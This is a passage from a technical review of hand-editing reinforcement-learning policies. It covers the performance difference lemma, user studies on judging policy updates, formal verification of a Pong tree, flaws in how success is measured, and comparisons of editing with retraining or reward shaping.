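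Training can also work against a sensible rule. In a pilot test that Zhu describes, the language model made the steering depend on how fast the car was already turning. The weight on turning speed was supposed to be negative, to damp wobble. But people driving through a bend steer in the direction the car is turning, so training on their demonstrations made the weight positive and the car wobbled more. The person teaching the car would have had to work out why.

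For the same reason, a warm start like a ProLoNet is a risky way to add a constraint. If the delivery robot's owner built the School Street rule into the starting tree without adding a penalty to the reward, training would tend to weaken the rule, because the robot would still get more reward by breaking it. Silva and Gombolay don't describe any way to keep training from changing a rule.

An InterPReT program can contain fixed numbers as well as trainable ones. One participant noticed that the system's summary used a value called "border" for sharp corners, and asked for maximum speed whenever "border" was below 0.4. The language model wrote that threshold into the code as a constant, so training couldn't change it. None of these participants came much closer to editing the code directly, and this one could refer to the feature because its name was in the summary.

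## Why can a sensible edit make a policy worse, and can people tell?

An edit changes what an agent does in some states, which changes the states it reaches later. Someone who judges the edit by the situations they have already watched can therefore approve a change that lowers the return. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found in *Assessing Policy Updates* that people who compared an agent's old and new behavior on a familiar board rejected only 42% of the updates that made it worse overall.

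### The faster delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot's owner edits its program to make it drive faster. On a quiet street, one step of faster driving is worth 1 point. On a crowded street it costs 3 points, because the robot is more likely to hit someone. The robot has been spending 90% of its steps on quiet streets and 10% on crowded ones, so the edit looks like a gain of 0.6 points per step:

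0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

But the faster robot gets through the quiet streets in fewer steps and then gets stuck among pedestrians. It now spends 60% of its steps on quiet streets and 40% on crowded ones:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

The edit made the robot perform worse even though the owner was right about how faster driving would affect each kind of street. The edit would have had no net effect if 25% of steps had been on crowded streets.

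Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general rule, now known as the performance difference lemma:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)]

- π is the old policy and π′ is the edited one.
- J is a policy's expected return, and γ is the discount factor, which has to be below 1 here.
- A^π(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s. It is the change in expected return if the agent takes a once, instead of following the old policy, and then follows the old policy from the next step on.
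- E is the average over the states and actions that occur under the edited policy. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so earlier steps count for more.

The robot's percentages are shares weighted in this way. If γ is 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so the edit lowers the return by 6 points. Using the old shares, the owner would have predicted a gain of 6 points.

The proof uses the fact that, on average, the advantage of a step equals its reward, plus γ times the old policy's expected return from the next state, minus the old policy's expected return from the current state. If you add up the discounted advantages along a run of the edited policy, each "next state" term cancels the "current state" term of the following step. This leaves the edited policy's total discounted reward minus the old policy's expected return from the start.

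The advantage includes the later consequences of changing an action only once, so the new visit shares are needed to account for the consequences of changing it every time.

### Why the old visits mislead

Training algorithms have a problem similar to that of the robot's owner, who has rarely watched the robot in a crowd. Sandhu and Parr (2026) explain in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* that an algorithm's estimates can be poor in states the current policy rarely visits, so it can make bad changes to what the policy does there. Changes elsewhere may then send the new policy into those states often.

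Kakade and Langford's remedy was to mix the policies, so that the agent follows the new one on only a small fraction of its steps. For the delivery robot with γ at 0.9, their formula guarantees an improvement only if the robot follows the edit on at most about 1.2% of its steps. A hand edit normally applies every time its condition holds, so it has no such guarantee. But the formula is very cautious because it covers the worst case. Sandhu and Parr point out that popular training algorithms change the policy much more in each update than the theory allows, and people still use them widely. Their own method keeps the old policy as the reference while another policy gathers experience in the states the next one is likely to visit. An owner can do something similar by running the edited program in a simulator before putting it on the robot.

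Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that an edit cannot lower the return, however it changes the visit shares, if its average advantage is zero or higher in every state. A harmful edit must therefore be worse than the old policy in at least one state that the agent reaches. The robot's owner could look for that state and narrow the edit, for example by allowing faster driving only when nobody is nearby. The robot would then behave as before in crowds, and the edit could do no harm if the owner is right that driving faster is no worse on quiet streets.

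All of this applies to whichever reward J measures. An edit that changes the goal, like the one in Seaquest, can lower J and still do what its author wanted.

A small edit can also have a very large effect, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it matters. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which an agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The largest reward lies just below the row near its left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. With a limit of 30 steps, the best policy earns 30. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy in every state but one, where it should have gone down, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right is wrong everywhere except at the right end, yet earns more than 29.

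A tree policy shows neither of the quantities in the lemma. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, point out that a tree of actions leaves out the value of each state and where the agent goes next. They fit trees that describe an existing agent, and store at each leaf an estimated value and the probability of moving to each other leaf. In a simple driving task, these trees needed more leaves than trees fitted only to actions, but eventually predicted the agent's actions almost as well. A display like this could help an editor see which later states a change might affect. But its probabilities describe the old policy, so the software would have to run the edited policy and recalculate them.

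### Faults an edit can introduce

The faster robot's program did what its owner intended. Edits can also contain ordinary programming mistakes, and some are hard to see because each line looks right.

Suppose the owner adds a rule to call for help when the battery is below 5%, but puts it underneath the rule that sends the robot to the charger below 20%. The new rule never runs, because the earlier one already applies in every case. Software can find many such rules by comparing thresholds, as the pruning algorithm did with the Overcooked trees. But Marton and colleagues, who prune their trees in the same way, excluded a set of grid-world tasks because the features there also constrain one another. For example, if there is a wall in front of the agent, no other object can be there, and software can't detect this from the thresholds alone.

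An unreachable rule does no immediate damage, which is part of the problem, because the owner still believes the robot will call for help. *Common Bugs in Scratch Programs* (2021) examined 250 suspected bugs in programs written in Scratch, a language for beginners, and 32 were false alarms. Of the other 218, only about a third caused a failure, while 96 had no visible effect and 52 were in code that never ran. In *Common Patterns in Block-Based Robot Programs* (2022), about 90% of the real bugs caused failures, and some of the most common ones, such as never switching off a motor, always did. Neither study looked at learned policies, so it's unclear which figure is closer to what someone editing a policy should expect.

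Rule order can also cause harm. If the owner moves the battery rule above the obstacle rule, a robot with a low battery will drive to the charger even when someone is standing in front of it, although each rule is still sensible on its own. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) explains that, in general, a reader can't understand a rule in an ordered list without all the rules before it. Unordered rules avoid this problem, but the software then needs another way to choose between rules that conflict.

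Endless loops are easy to create in a program policy. In one common Scratch bug, a loop that never ends sits inside another loop, so the outer loop runs only once. The soccer programs that Kim and colleagues generated from narrated demonstrations could deadlock in a similar way. A tree has no loops in its code, but the agent can still repeat the same moves over and over. Suppose the owner adds a rule that sends the robot back whenever it is more than 2 kilometers from the shop, and a customer lives 2.5 kilometers away. The robot will turn back just past 2 kilometers, head for the same customer once it is within the limit, and repeat this until its battery runs low.

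An edit can also rely on a feature that later stops being informative. The ban on School Street uses the hour to predict when children will be there. If the school starts opening at half past nine, the rule will keep the robot out while the street is empty and let it in when the children arrive. The Pong policies that followed the opponent's paddle had learned a similar shortcut, and a person can easily write one by hand.

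Studies of trigger-action rules, the if-then rules that connect smart-home devices and online services, provide some related evidence on how people cope with such faults. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* identifies ten classes of bug, covering control flow, timing and mistaken expectations, and reports a study in which 153 people saw a series of ready-made rules, half of them with bugs. Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, gave 15 people a tool that flags possible problems and simulates the rules step by step. The tool helped them find and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms. Smart-home rules are a reasonable comparison for short policies, but a policy's rules also determine where the agent goes next, so its faults may be harder to trace.

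### Can people tell whether an agent has improved?

Solomon and colleagues tested how well people judge a changed policy. They recruited 308 people online and analyzed results from 280, excluding those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check. Sessions typically took about 25 minutes.

The agent moved around a grid for up to 70 steps. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these rules, passed through a short quiz and played three practice games themselves. They then went through five rounds with the agent:

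1. The participant watched the agent play on one board.
2. They went through its moves and corrected any they disagreed with.
3. The software selected a new policy from a small set that the researchers had trained beforehand. It chose the candidate that agreed most often with all the participant's corrections so far.
4. The participant saw information about the change and accepted or rejected the new policy.

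Each person was in one of four groups, which differed in what they saw at the last step:

- **No demonstration** (69 people). A message announced the update, and the software adopted it automatically.
- **Same board** (62 people). The old and new policies played side by side on the board that the person had just corrected.
- **Random board** (76 people). They played side by side on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
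- **Largest difference** (73 people). They played side by side on the board where their scores differed most.

The researchers told people beforehand that an update could make the agent better or worse. They counted a choice as correct overall if the chosen policy had the higher average score on the 18 boards. They also recorded whether the chosen policy was the better one on the board the person had corrected.

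In the group without a demonstration, updates improved the agent on the corrected board 74% of the time, but only 65% of the time across all boards. Someone who accepted every update without paying attention to the agent would therefore be right about two times out of three, which is a useful baseline.

People who saw the largest difference made the most correct choices overall, significantly more than each of the other groups. For the corrected board alone, people who saw that same board did best, although their advantage over the group without a demonstration wasn't significant (p = 0.088). Solomon and colleagues plot the overall rates without giving the numbers, but they do report some results separately for good and bad updates:

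| Choice | Same board | Largest difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall, when the update was harmful | 42.0% | 72.7% | 0.0002 |
| Correct for the corrected board, when the update was helpful | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.004 |

The people who saw the same board accepted 58% of the harmful updates. They may have read that board correctly, since an update can fix the agent's behavior on one board and damage it on others, which they couldn't see. Judging an update by one board is the same mistake as judging the delivery robot's edit by the old visit shares.

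The p-values are probably too small, because the test must have treated each person's five choices as independent. The test statistic for the overall comparison between these two groups is 24,771, but with one score per person it could be at most 62 × 73 = 4,526. A gap of 30 percentage points is still large, and a good choice of example plausibly helps people a lot.

Better choices also led to somewhat better agents. The final agents averaged 9.77 points in the largest-difference group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 without a demonstration. At the end, each person could play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. In the largest-difference group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). No other group showed this pattern.

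People's satisfaction was a poor guide to which display worked. Average satisfaction was nearly equal, at 4.98 for the same-board display and 4.90 for the largest-difference display. People rated the same-board display higher for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042). A designer who asked users which display they preferred could easily choose the same-board display, which hides more of the harm.

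To choose the board with the largest difference, however, the software needs both policies' scores on every candidate board, and with those it could simply report which policy has the higher average. Showing only that board can also mislead people, because a policy that does much worse on it but slightly better on 17 others might still have the higher average. The demonstrations are more useful when the score leaves out something that people care about and can recognize when they see it.

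None of the participants edited a policy or saw its rules. Someone who changes one line of a tree has the advantage of knowing which states the line covers, so they can start looking there. But they may be more inclined to trust a change they wrote themselves. A small edit might make no difference on most boards, so choosing the right example could matter even more than it did here.

### Re-running old cases and trying new ones

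The simplest check is to save some situations and run the edited policy on them again. This catches obvious damage, but the saved situations may not reveal the edit's effect at all. For example, *In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a tree that tests whether a feature is at least 1. If no state in a run has a value between 1 and 2, changing the threshold to 2 leaves the whole run unchanged. The paper uses this to speed up its search for good trees by skipping those whose behavior is already known.

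An editor can use the same fact to choose which cases to run. When the delivery robot's owner raised the battery threshold from 10% to 20%, the edit could affect only runs in which the battery was between those values while no obstacle was in the way. A hundred saved runs with a full battery would all pass without testing the edit. Once the robot takes a different action, the rest of the old recording is out of date, so the owner has to run the new policy instead of checking its choices against the recorded states.

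Choosing cases by how often they occur isn't safe either. Ringer and Tokic, whose pruning algorithm re-runs the policy after every cut, warn that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for keeping the reward high. A node that triggers an emergency stop is one example.

Testing in a changed environment can reveal faults that every saved case misses. The lazy opponent in Pong exposed the policies' reliance on the wrong paddle because it separated two things that usually moved together. The robot's owner could do the same by changing the school's opening time in the simulator, or by adding a customer just beyond the 2-kilometer line. It is hard to know what to vary, because people are most likely to test for problems they have already thought of, which they are also least likely to have left in the program.

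### A proof for toy Pong

Formal verification checks every state that a mathematical description allows, so no one has to choose which cases to check. Bastani and colleagues used it on a simplified Pong with no opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and a paddle at the bottom has to keep it in play. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The paddle can move left, move right or stay.

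Their tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in ordinary tests, keeping the ball in play for the full 250 steps. They then tried to prove that it would never lose. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies after each return. The tree's tests divide the possible states into regions, and in each region the ball and paddle move by a fixed linear formula, so the researchers could write the question as a set of linear conditions. They used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, to look for a starting state from which the ball would fail to return in time.

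Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the distilled policy can move the paddle back and forth and miss the ball. The original neural network didn't fail from this starting state, so distillation probably introduced the fault, although the network may have had other faults that nobody could check for.

Bastani and colleagues examined the failure by hand and found two separate repairs. In the first, they edited the policy directly by finding a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action and adding a test at the top that chose a safer action there. The second changed the environment by making the paddle one unit longer. They reran the verification after each repair and proved, in less than five seconds each time, that the paddle would never miss. The paper's introduction mentions only the longer paddle, but its results describe both repairs.

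This is the best-supported author edit of a tree policy so far, because the proof covers all the starting states in the model and accounts for any new states the edit leads to. The software also found a concrete failure state for the editor to work from. Finding such a state is often the hardest part of a repair, as the SCoBots work on Pong showed.

But the method needs an exact description of how the environment works. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they couldn't check whether their 769-node tree ever loses that game. They could only calculate how far the state can change before the tree picks a different action, which doesn't show whether the action is right. For cart pole, they used a linear approximation of the motion to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down, so a robot could satisfy any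 rule about School Street by never leaving the shop.

Newer tools can check trees when chance affects the outcome. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, use a model checker, a program that calculates a policy's exact probability of success from a full description of the environment. In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it south instead. An earlier tool needed 33 nodes to represent the best policy exactly. The new one needs 21, or five if the user accepts a loss of up to 0.001 in the probability of success.

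Some of the saving comes from leaving out states that the best policy never reaches, such as those in one column of the grid. This is safe for the original policy, but an edit can send the robot into that column, where the tree's choice of action is essentially arbitrary. Anyone who edits such a tree should run the model checker again, even after changing one leaf.

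## How was success measured, and what can those measures show?

None of the main studies reports how long anyone took to reach a working fix. Most report a score before and after the change, a measure that works well for some kinds of edit and badly for others.

| Study | Who made the change | People making it | Outcome | Comparison | Time recorded? | Untouched behavior rechecked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
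| *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* | Participants | 3 | Return | Original program | 30-minute limit only | Only through the return |
| Paleja and colleagues | Participants | 10 of 50 | Game score, ratings | Four other groups of ten | Whole session only | Only through the score |
| Kohler and colleagues | Researchers | None recruited | Divers saved, game score | Unedited programs | No | In Pong, not in Seaquest |
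| Bastani and colleagues | Researchers | None recruited | Proof that the paddle never misses | Unedited tree | Proof only | Yes, for every modeled start |
| Abbas and Seraj | Researchers, seven AI editors | None recruited | Success on unseen starts | Unedited policy | Limit on practice runs | Yes, on the same task |
| Silva and Gombolay | Participants wrote trees | 15 | Reward | Random trees | Approximate session length | Not applicable |
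| Zhu and colleagues | Participants gave instructions | 17 of 34 | Driving speed | 17 people giving only demonstrations | Whole session only | New tracks and starts |

### When return is the wrong test

Return is a good measure of a bug fix if the reward already describes what people want. It covers everything the agent does in an episode, including side effects the editor never thought about. But it doesn't show whether someone repaired the old policy or replaced it. Percentage gains in return can also look very large when the original score was low, as they did in Karel.

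Return is a poor test of an edit that is meant to change the goal. Let J be the expected return under the old reward, and suppose training has found the best possible policy for it, π*. Then every edited policy π′ satisfies

J(π′) ≤ J(π*)

No edit can raise this score, even if it serves the new goal well. An edit that never takes effect keeps the full score, so it rates at least as high as one that works.

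Suppose the delivery robot used to deliver six parcels an hour, for 60 points, while the unluckiest customer waited 90 minutes. After the owner tells it to serve whoever has waited longest, it delivers five parcels an hour and nobody waits more than 40 minutes. The old return falls from 60 to 50, although the edit did what the owner wanted. Real policies are usually suboptimal, so an edit might happen to raise the old return too, but that wouldn't show that customers were waiting less.

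Studies could instead measure how often the agent does what the editor intended, as Kohler and colleagues did with the divers in Seaquest. That rate needs to be reported with the old return, because alone it would not show whether the new behavior lowers performance or whether the policy has faults elsewhere.

A policy can also show the intended behavior and still fail at the task. Abbas and Seraj gave one of their AI editors more time to work on a robot that stacks cubes. Its edit removed the wrong decision it targeted, but the robot still couldn't place the third cube precisely enough to complete the stack.

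### Fixed cases and broken cases

An overall success rate can hide new failures caused by an edit. When one of these AI editors changed the policy for putting a cube and a banana in a bowl, successes rose from 11 to 27 out of 64 unseen starts. The edit fixed 22 starts but broke 6 that had succeeded before. (The 5 and 30 successes in the comparison with the researchers' own edit apparently come from separate runs.)

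If the edit made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be a new success or a new failure. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would then be about 0.004, or 0.026 after correcting for testing seven tasks. This is good evidence of an overall improvement, but it doesn't show that the edit caused all six new failures. Many results change even between two runs of an unchanged policy, so some or all of the six could be due to chance. Running every start several times would help distinguish failures caused by the edit from those due to chance.

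Testing in a changed environment checks whether the policy still relies on a shortcut. Editing a policy to do well there could make it worse at the ordinary task, so researchers need to report both scores, as Kohler and colleagues did for Pong.

### Best score, last score and time

A participant's best score shows that they found a good policy at some point, but their last score is usually more useful because it measures the policy they would have if they stopped there. The difference between the two scores matters most when one group's policies vary more than another's, as the editors' policies may have in Overcooked.

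Suppose two groups each average 200 points over four rounds, with scores that follow a bell curve. One group keeps the same policy, and its scores have a standard deviation of 20. The other makes edits that are no better than random, which raises the standard deviation to 40. The highest of four independent scores is expected to be about 1.03 standard deviations above the average, so the expected best scores are roughly 221 and 241. The editing group's expected best score is about 20 points higher, even though its edits didn't improve its average.

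Time to a working fix would be a much more direct measure of whether editing is quick. Researchers would have to define "working" in advance, preferably as a minimum score on cases the participant hasn't seen, and count the people who never reach it. Among the participant studies, the InterPReT sessions come closest to measuring this because people decided when to stop teaching their cars, but they may have stopped because they were satisfied or bored.

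Leaving failures out of a comparison of repair times can reverse the result. In a hypothetical study, four of ten people fix a fault by editing the policy, in 8 minutes each, and the other six are still stuck at the 30-minute limit. In a second group, nine of ten people fix it by retraining, in 15 minutes each. Among the people who succeeded, editing looks almost twice as fast, even though most of the editors failed. It would be better to report the share of people with a working fix at each point in time. After 10 minutes, that share is 40% for editing and zero for retraining, but by 20 minutes it is still 40% for editing and has reached 90% for retraining.

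A record of the edits would help explain such results. *Editable XAI* (2026), a study outside reinforcement learning in which people edited decision-tree rules, includes one. Most edits in the study changed the structure of the rules, and people adjusted thresholds mainly in later rounds, as minor refinements. For one participant, who worked with an AI that also proposed edits, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.8% after four AI edits and eventually reached 73.8%.

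### What ten people per group can show

With ten people in each group, a study will usually miss all but very large effects. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/10), or about 0.45 standard deviations of individual scores. To be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided t-test, the observed difference must be at least about 2.1 standard errors, or 0.94 standard deviations.

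The true difference has to be larger than that for a study to detect it reliably, because chance can make the observed difference smaller. For a power of 80%, meaning that the test detects the difference four times out of five, the usual approximation with n people per group is

d ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. With n = 10 this gives 1.25, and the exact calculation for such small groups gives about 1.3. If the true difference is 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would consider large, the test detects it only about 40% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 18% of the time.

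In Overcooked, ten people rated the tree editor's usability at 58 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. If another ten people rated an improved editor and their ratings varied as much, its true average would have to be about 95, or 1.3 standard deviations higher, for the test to detect the improvement 80% of the time.

Paleja and colleagues also compared five groups with one another, making ten comparisons. Splitting the 5% error rate equally among them would raise the detectable difference to about 1.8 standard deviations. They used other tests and corrections, so this isn't the exact figure for their study, but their null results are clearly weak evidence that editing had no effect. In Forced Coordination, editing could have helped or harmed people enough to matter without the study detecting it.

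Studies with small groups tend to exaggerate the effects they find to be significant. For example, if the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, a t-test with ten people per group can reach significance only when the observed difference is at least 0.94 standard deviations, almost twice the true value.

Researchers need a non-inferiority test to show that an edited policy is as good as another. They decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Ringer and Tokic use this term for the return check in their pruning method. The Overcooked study set no such limit for comparing editors with the network group.

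Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 64 people per group, or 128 in total. A study needs fewer people if everyone tries both methods, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's scores with the two methods have a correlation of 0.7, about 21 people would be enough. They would need a different fault for each method, though, or they would start the second attempt already knowing the answer.

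### Useful to whom?

People can perform better with one kind of policy description and still prefer another. Tambwekar and colleagues tested this with 231 people recruited online, who watched a simulated car on a highway and predicted what it would do next. Each person saw the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a text description, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a program of if-else statements.

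Everyone first made four predictions from short videos, choosing from five options each time and rating their confidence. They then made four more with the policy description to help them. The researchers combined correctness and confidence into one score:

score = Σ c₂ₙδ₂ₙ − Σ c₁ₙδ₁ₙ

The first sum covers the four predictions made with the description, and the second covers the four made without it. Confidence c runs from 0.2 to 1, and δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A participant who was always fully confident, but was wrong every time before seeing the description and right every time after, would score 4 − (−4) = 8.

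When people could see the description, those given the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those given the simplified text (p < 0.001), and about 1.1 more than those given the original text (p < 0.01). On the combined score, people given the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those given the simplified text, and people given the program scored 1.4 points higher than those given the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001).

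The advantage of trees didn't extend to people with little computing experience, whose prediction scores were better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. The differences above are therefore not a good reason to give every user a tree. They also may not be simple differences between group averages, because the regression behind them takes people's backgrounds into account.

Before the predictions, half of the videos showed the car reaching the finish line and half showed it crashing, although the policy was the same in both. Participants who saw it succeed had a more positive attitude afterwards (p < 0.05), but the researchers found no such effect on participants' predictions. A questionnaire given after a lucky round could therefore easily make an edit look better than it is.

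The soccer players who corrected programs by talking were similarly positive. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), apparently another account of the same study, reports that 16 of the 20 players found the decision flow easy to understand and debug. All 20 found the avatar's narrated play easy to follow and diagnose in general. Yet seven of their programs hadn't improved.

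Ratings are still worth collecting, because people won't use an editor they find unpleasant or exhausting. Workload questionnaires such as NASA-TLX can show whether better scores came with more mental demand, effort or frustration. Participants in the Overcooked study filled in this questionnaire after every round, but the paper doesn't report how the groups compared.

Tests of prediction are more objective than ratings, but they don't measure repair either. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people used a decision tree to work out its next action in situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded the participants' accuracy, response time and trust.

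Measures that involve no people, such as Kohler and colleagues' computing times, can be even less relevant to an editor's needs. Their Python programs took 79 microseconds on average to choose an action, while trees with the same number of tests took 236 when run with a standard software library. This threefold difference comes mainly from how the software runs the tests, and it doesn't suggest that the programs are three times easier to read.

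### A fuller design, from email sorting

Research on text classifiers, programs that sort messages by topic, offers a better model for a study of editing. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) compared people who could see and correct a classifier's reasons with people who could only give it more examples. The study measured accuracy throughout the session, counted every correction, and tested people's understanding afterwards.

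Their software, EluciDebug, looked like an email program with one folder for hockey and one for baseball. It started with five labeled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabeled ones. The classifier estimated how strongly each word pointed to a topic:

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is how often the word appears in the labeled messages on that topic, p is an adjustable extra count that is normally 1, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear 100 times in total in the hockey messages, and "puck" appears 3 times. The estimate for "puck" is (1 + 3)/(10 + 100), or about 0.04. A user who thinks "puck" should count for more can drag its bar upwards. If this raises p for "puck" to 8, the estimate becomes 11/117, or about 0.09.

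When the user labels more messages, EluciDebug recalculates p so that the new data don't gradually outweigh the correction. The trees in the wildfire study did not protect corrections in this way.

None of the 77 participants had taken more than an introductory programming course. Forty could see explanations, add or remove words, adjust each word's importance and label messages. The other 37 could only label messages. Everyone practiced on messages about other topics and then had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The software recorded the classifier's accuracy every 30 seconds.

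Accuracy was measured with F1, which combines precision (the share of messages in a folder that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier found). F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

| Average per person | Explanations and corrections | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | – |
| Words removed | 8.2 | – |
| Word weights adjusted | 18.3 | – |
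| Final F1, small word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, all words in labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the small word list that people worked with, the correction group ended up with better classifiers (p < 0.001). Each of their actions also improved F1 about twice as much as the other group's. But they took only about 108 actions in the half-hour, compared with 182 in the other group, so their advantage per minute was much smaller than their advantage per action.

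The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues later rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labeled messages. The labels-only group had supplied almost four times as many labels, and a classifier with more words could make better use of them (p < 0.001). If they had tested only the small word list, the researchers would have missed the conditions under which more training data beat hand correction. Studies of policy editing also need to compare editing with a strong alternative.

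To test understanding, the researchers showed people three training messages and asked how a classifier trained only on those would sort twelve new ones, and why. They graded only the reasons, since people could guess the topics, and did so without knowing which group each person was in. The correction group scored 52% higher, mostly because they identified less obvious words. However, only that group could see a display of the important words during the test, so some of the difference may reflect the display rather than what they had learned.

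Folder size also influenced the classifier, but both groups understood very little about its effect. The correction group averaged 1.8 out of 8 on questions about folder size, even though the explanations covered it. A similar test would be valuable for policies because it could identify which parts of a tree people misunderstand before they edit it.

People with better understanding tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation across both groups was only 0.28. Some of it could be because one group had better tools and scored higher on both measures. The study found no difference in workload, and the correction group rated their software as slightly more helpful (4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3).

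No study of policy editing has combined a timed record of performance, a count of each kind of correction, a graded test of understanding and a comparison with another way of fixing the same system. Even Kulesza and colleagues, who studied a classifier, didn't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of making corrections. The Overcooked study did, by including a tree that participants could see but not change. Kulesza and colleagues also gave people a classifier with too little training, rather than one with a known fault to find.

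EluciDebug highlighted every message whose predicted topic had just changed, so people could immediately see how a correction affected messages they hadn't been thinking about. A policy editor could likewise highlight the saved states where an edit changes the action. But a policy's actions, unlike a classifier's predictions, also affect which states come next, so the software would have to run the edited policy as well.

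## Does editing work more often or faster than retraining or changing the reward?

Nobody seems to have run a fair test comparing editing with retraining or changing the reward. The closest is a 2021 study in which 13 people repaired a game-playing agent in about 25 minutes on average. The researchers' attempts to fix the same agent by changing its reward took hours each, and none removed every fault. But the participants' repairs included a few seconds of retraining, so the study didn't test direct edits.

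### What a fair comparison needs

A fair study would give people of similar skill the same faulty policy and the same amount of time. The researchers would decide beforehand what counts as a fix, then randomly assign some people to edit the policy and the rest to retrain it or change the reward.

Each comparison so far lacks something needed to answer this question. The Overcooked study compared human editors with software that retrained the tree for five minutes at a time, with nobody deciding what to change. In Pong, the one-word edit and the nearly six hours of retraining addressed the same fault, but researchers did both, and those who made the edit already knew what was wrong. The Karel study gave participants 30 minutes per program and had no retraining group.

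All of the requirements are practical. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning at work spent 21 minutes with each of two tools for giving an agent feedback. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) timed people as they designed rewards in two ways. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), 15 experts had 15 minutes to look for faults in training code, and the researchers then counted how many more the experts found with a debugging tool. However, the researchers had marked where the faults were, which a study of repair shouldn't do if it is meant to measure the whole job.

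Abbas and Seraj compared two remedies for an instruction their robot misread, testing each from the same 64 starting positions. The unedited policy succeeded 57 times with clearer wording, and the edited policy succeeded 50 times with the original wording. This difference could be due to chance. The researchers built the edit from the clearer wording, so editing can't have been the quicker remedy here. Editing makes sense only if they can't control what users will type.

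*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete plan, which hasn't been run yet. The researchers would deliberately break agents, for example by making a temperature sensor in a simulated data center read 5°C too high. An AI coder would then repair each agent with the help of one explanation method, and the score would be the agent's performance after the repair. Because the coder could change parameters or retrain, the benchmark would compare explanation methods rather than kinds of repair. Limiting one group of coders to editing and another to retraining would provide much of the missing comparison, though still without human participants.

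### Three bugs in Super Mario

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, trained an agent on the first level of a Super Mario clone and then built a new level where it failed in three places. The agent ran into enemies when there were coins overhead, died when a platform blocked its jump onto an enemy, and jumped in circles forever in front of a trapped enemy.

The 13 participants weren't experts in reinforcement learning, though eight had a computer science background. They repaired the agent like this:

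1. The person pauses the game near the mistake and asks why Mario did one thing or didn't do another.
2. The software answers in template sentences. They name the features that seem to matter, the danger and the goal Mario is pursuing.
3. The person corrects the explanation from menus by choosing the relevant features, a better action and a goal, such as killing an enemy.
4. The software trains the agent in a small practice environment that fits this description, with the chosen goal as the only reward. Each try begins with the suggested action. After three successes, the software copies the new behavior into every state that matches the description.

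The last step took between 5 and 30 seconds on a laptop. The method combines editing and retraining, because the person decides where the policy changes and training determines most of what the agent does there.

Twelve of the 13 participants ended up with an agent that could finish the level, and the other couldn't stop the agent from jumping in circles. Repairing all three bugs took 24.67 minutes on average, or about 8 minutes per bug. Only eight people said they could make every change they wanted, partly because the agent's features didn't cover everything participants had in mind.

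The researchers then tried reward shaping, which adds rewards meant to steer the agent towards good behavior. They trained eight new agents, which took 3 to 7 hours each. Six of the agents fixed two bugs but still ran into enemies under coins, and the other two fixed none. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suspect that the remaining bug came from the agent's inaccurate model of how the game works, in which case a better reward might never have fixed it.

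Local repair was probably faster here, given the large gap between 25 minutes and several hours. It is unclear how much faster, because the paper doesn't report how long the researchers spent on the rewards, and they may have put less effort into the alternative than into their own method. Participants could also watch each repair and try again immediately. Nobody checked the repaired agents on other levels, which matters because a patch applies wherever its description fits.

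### Robots that nobody can retrain

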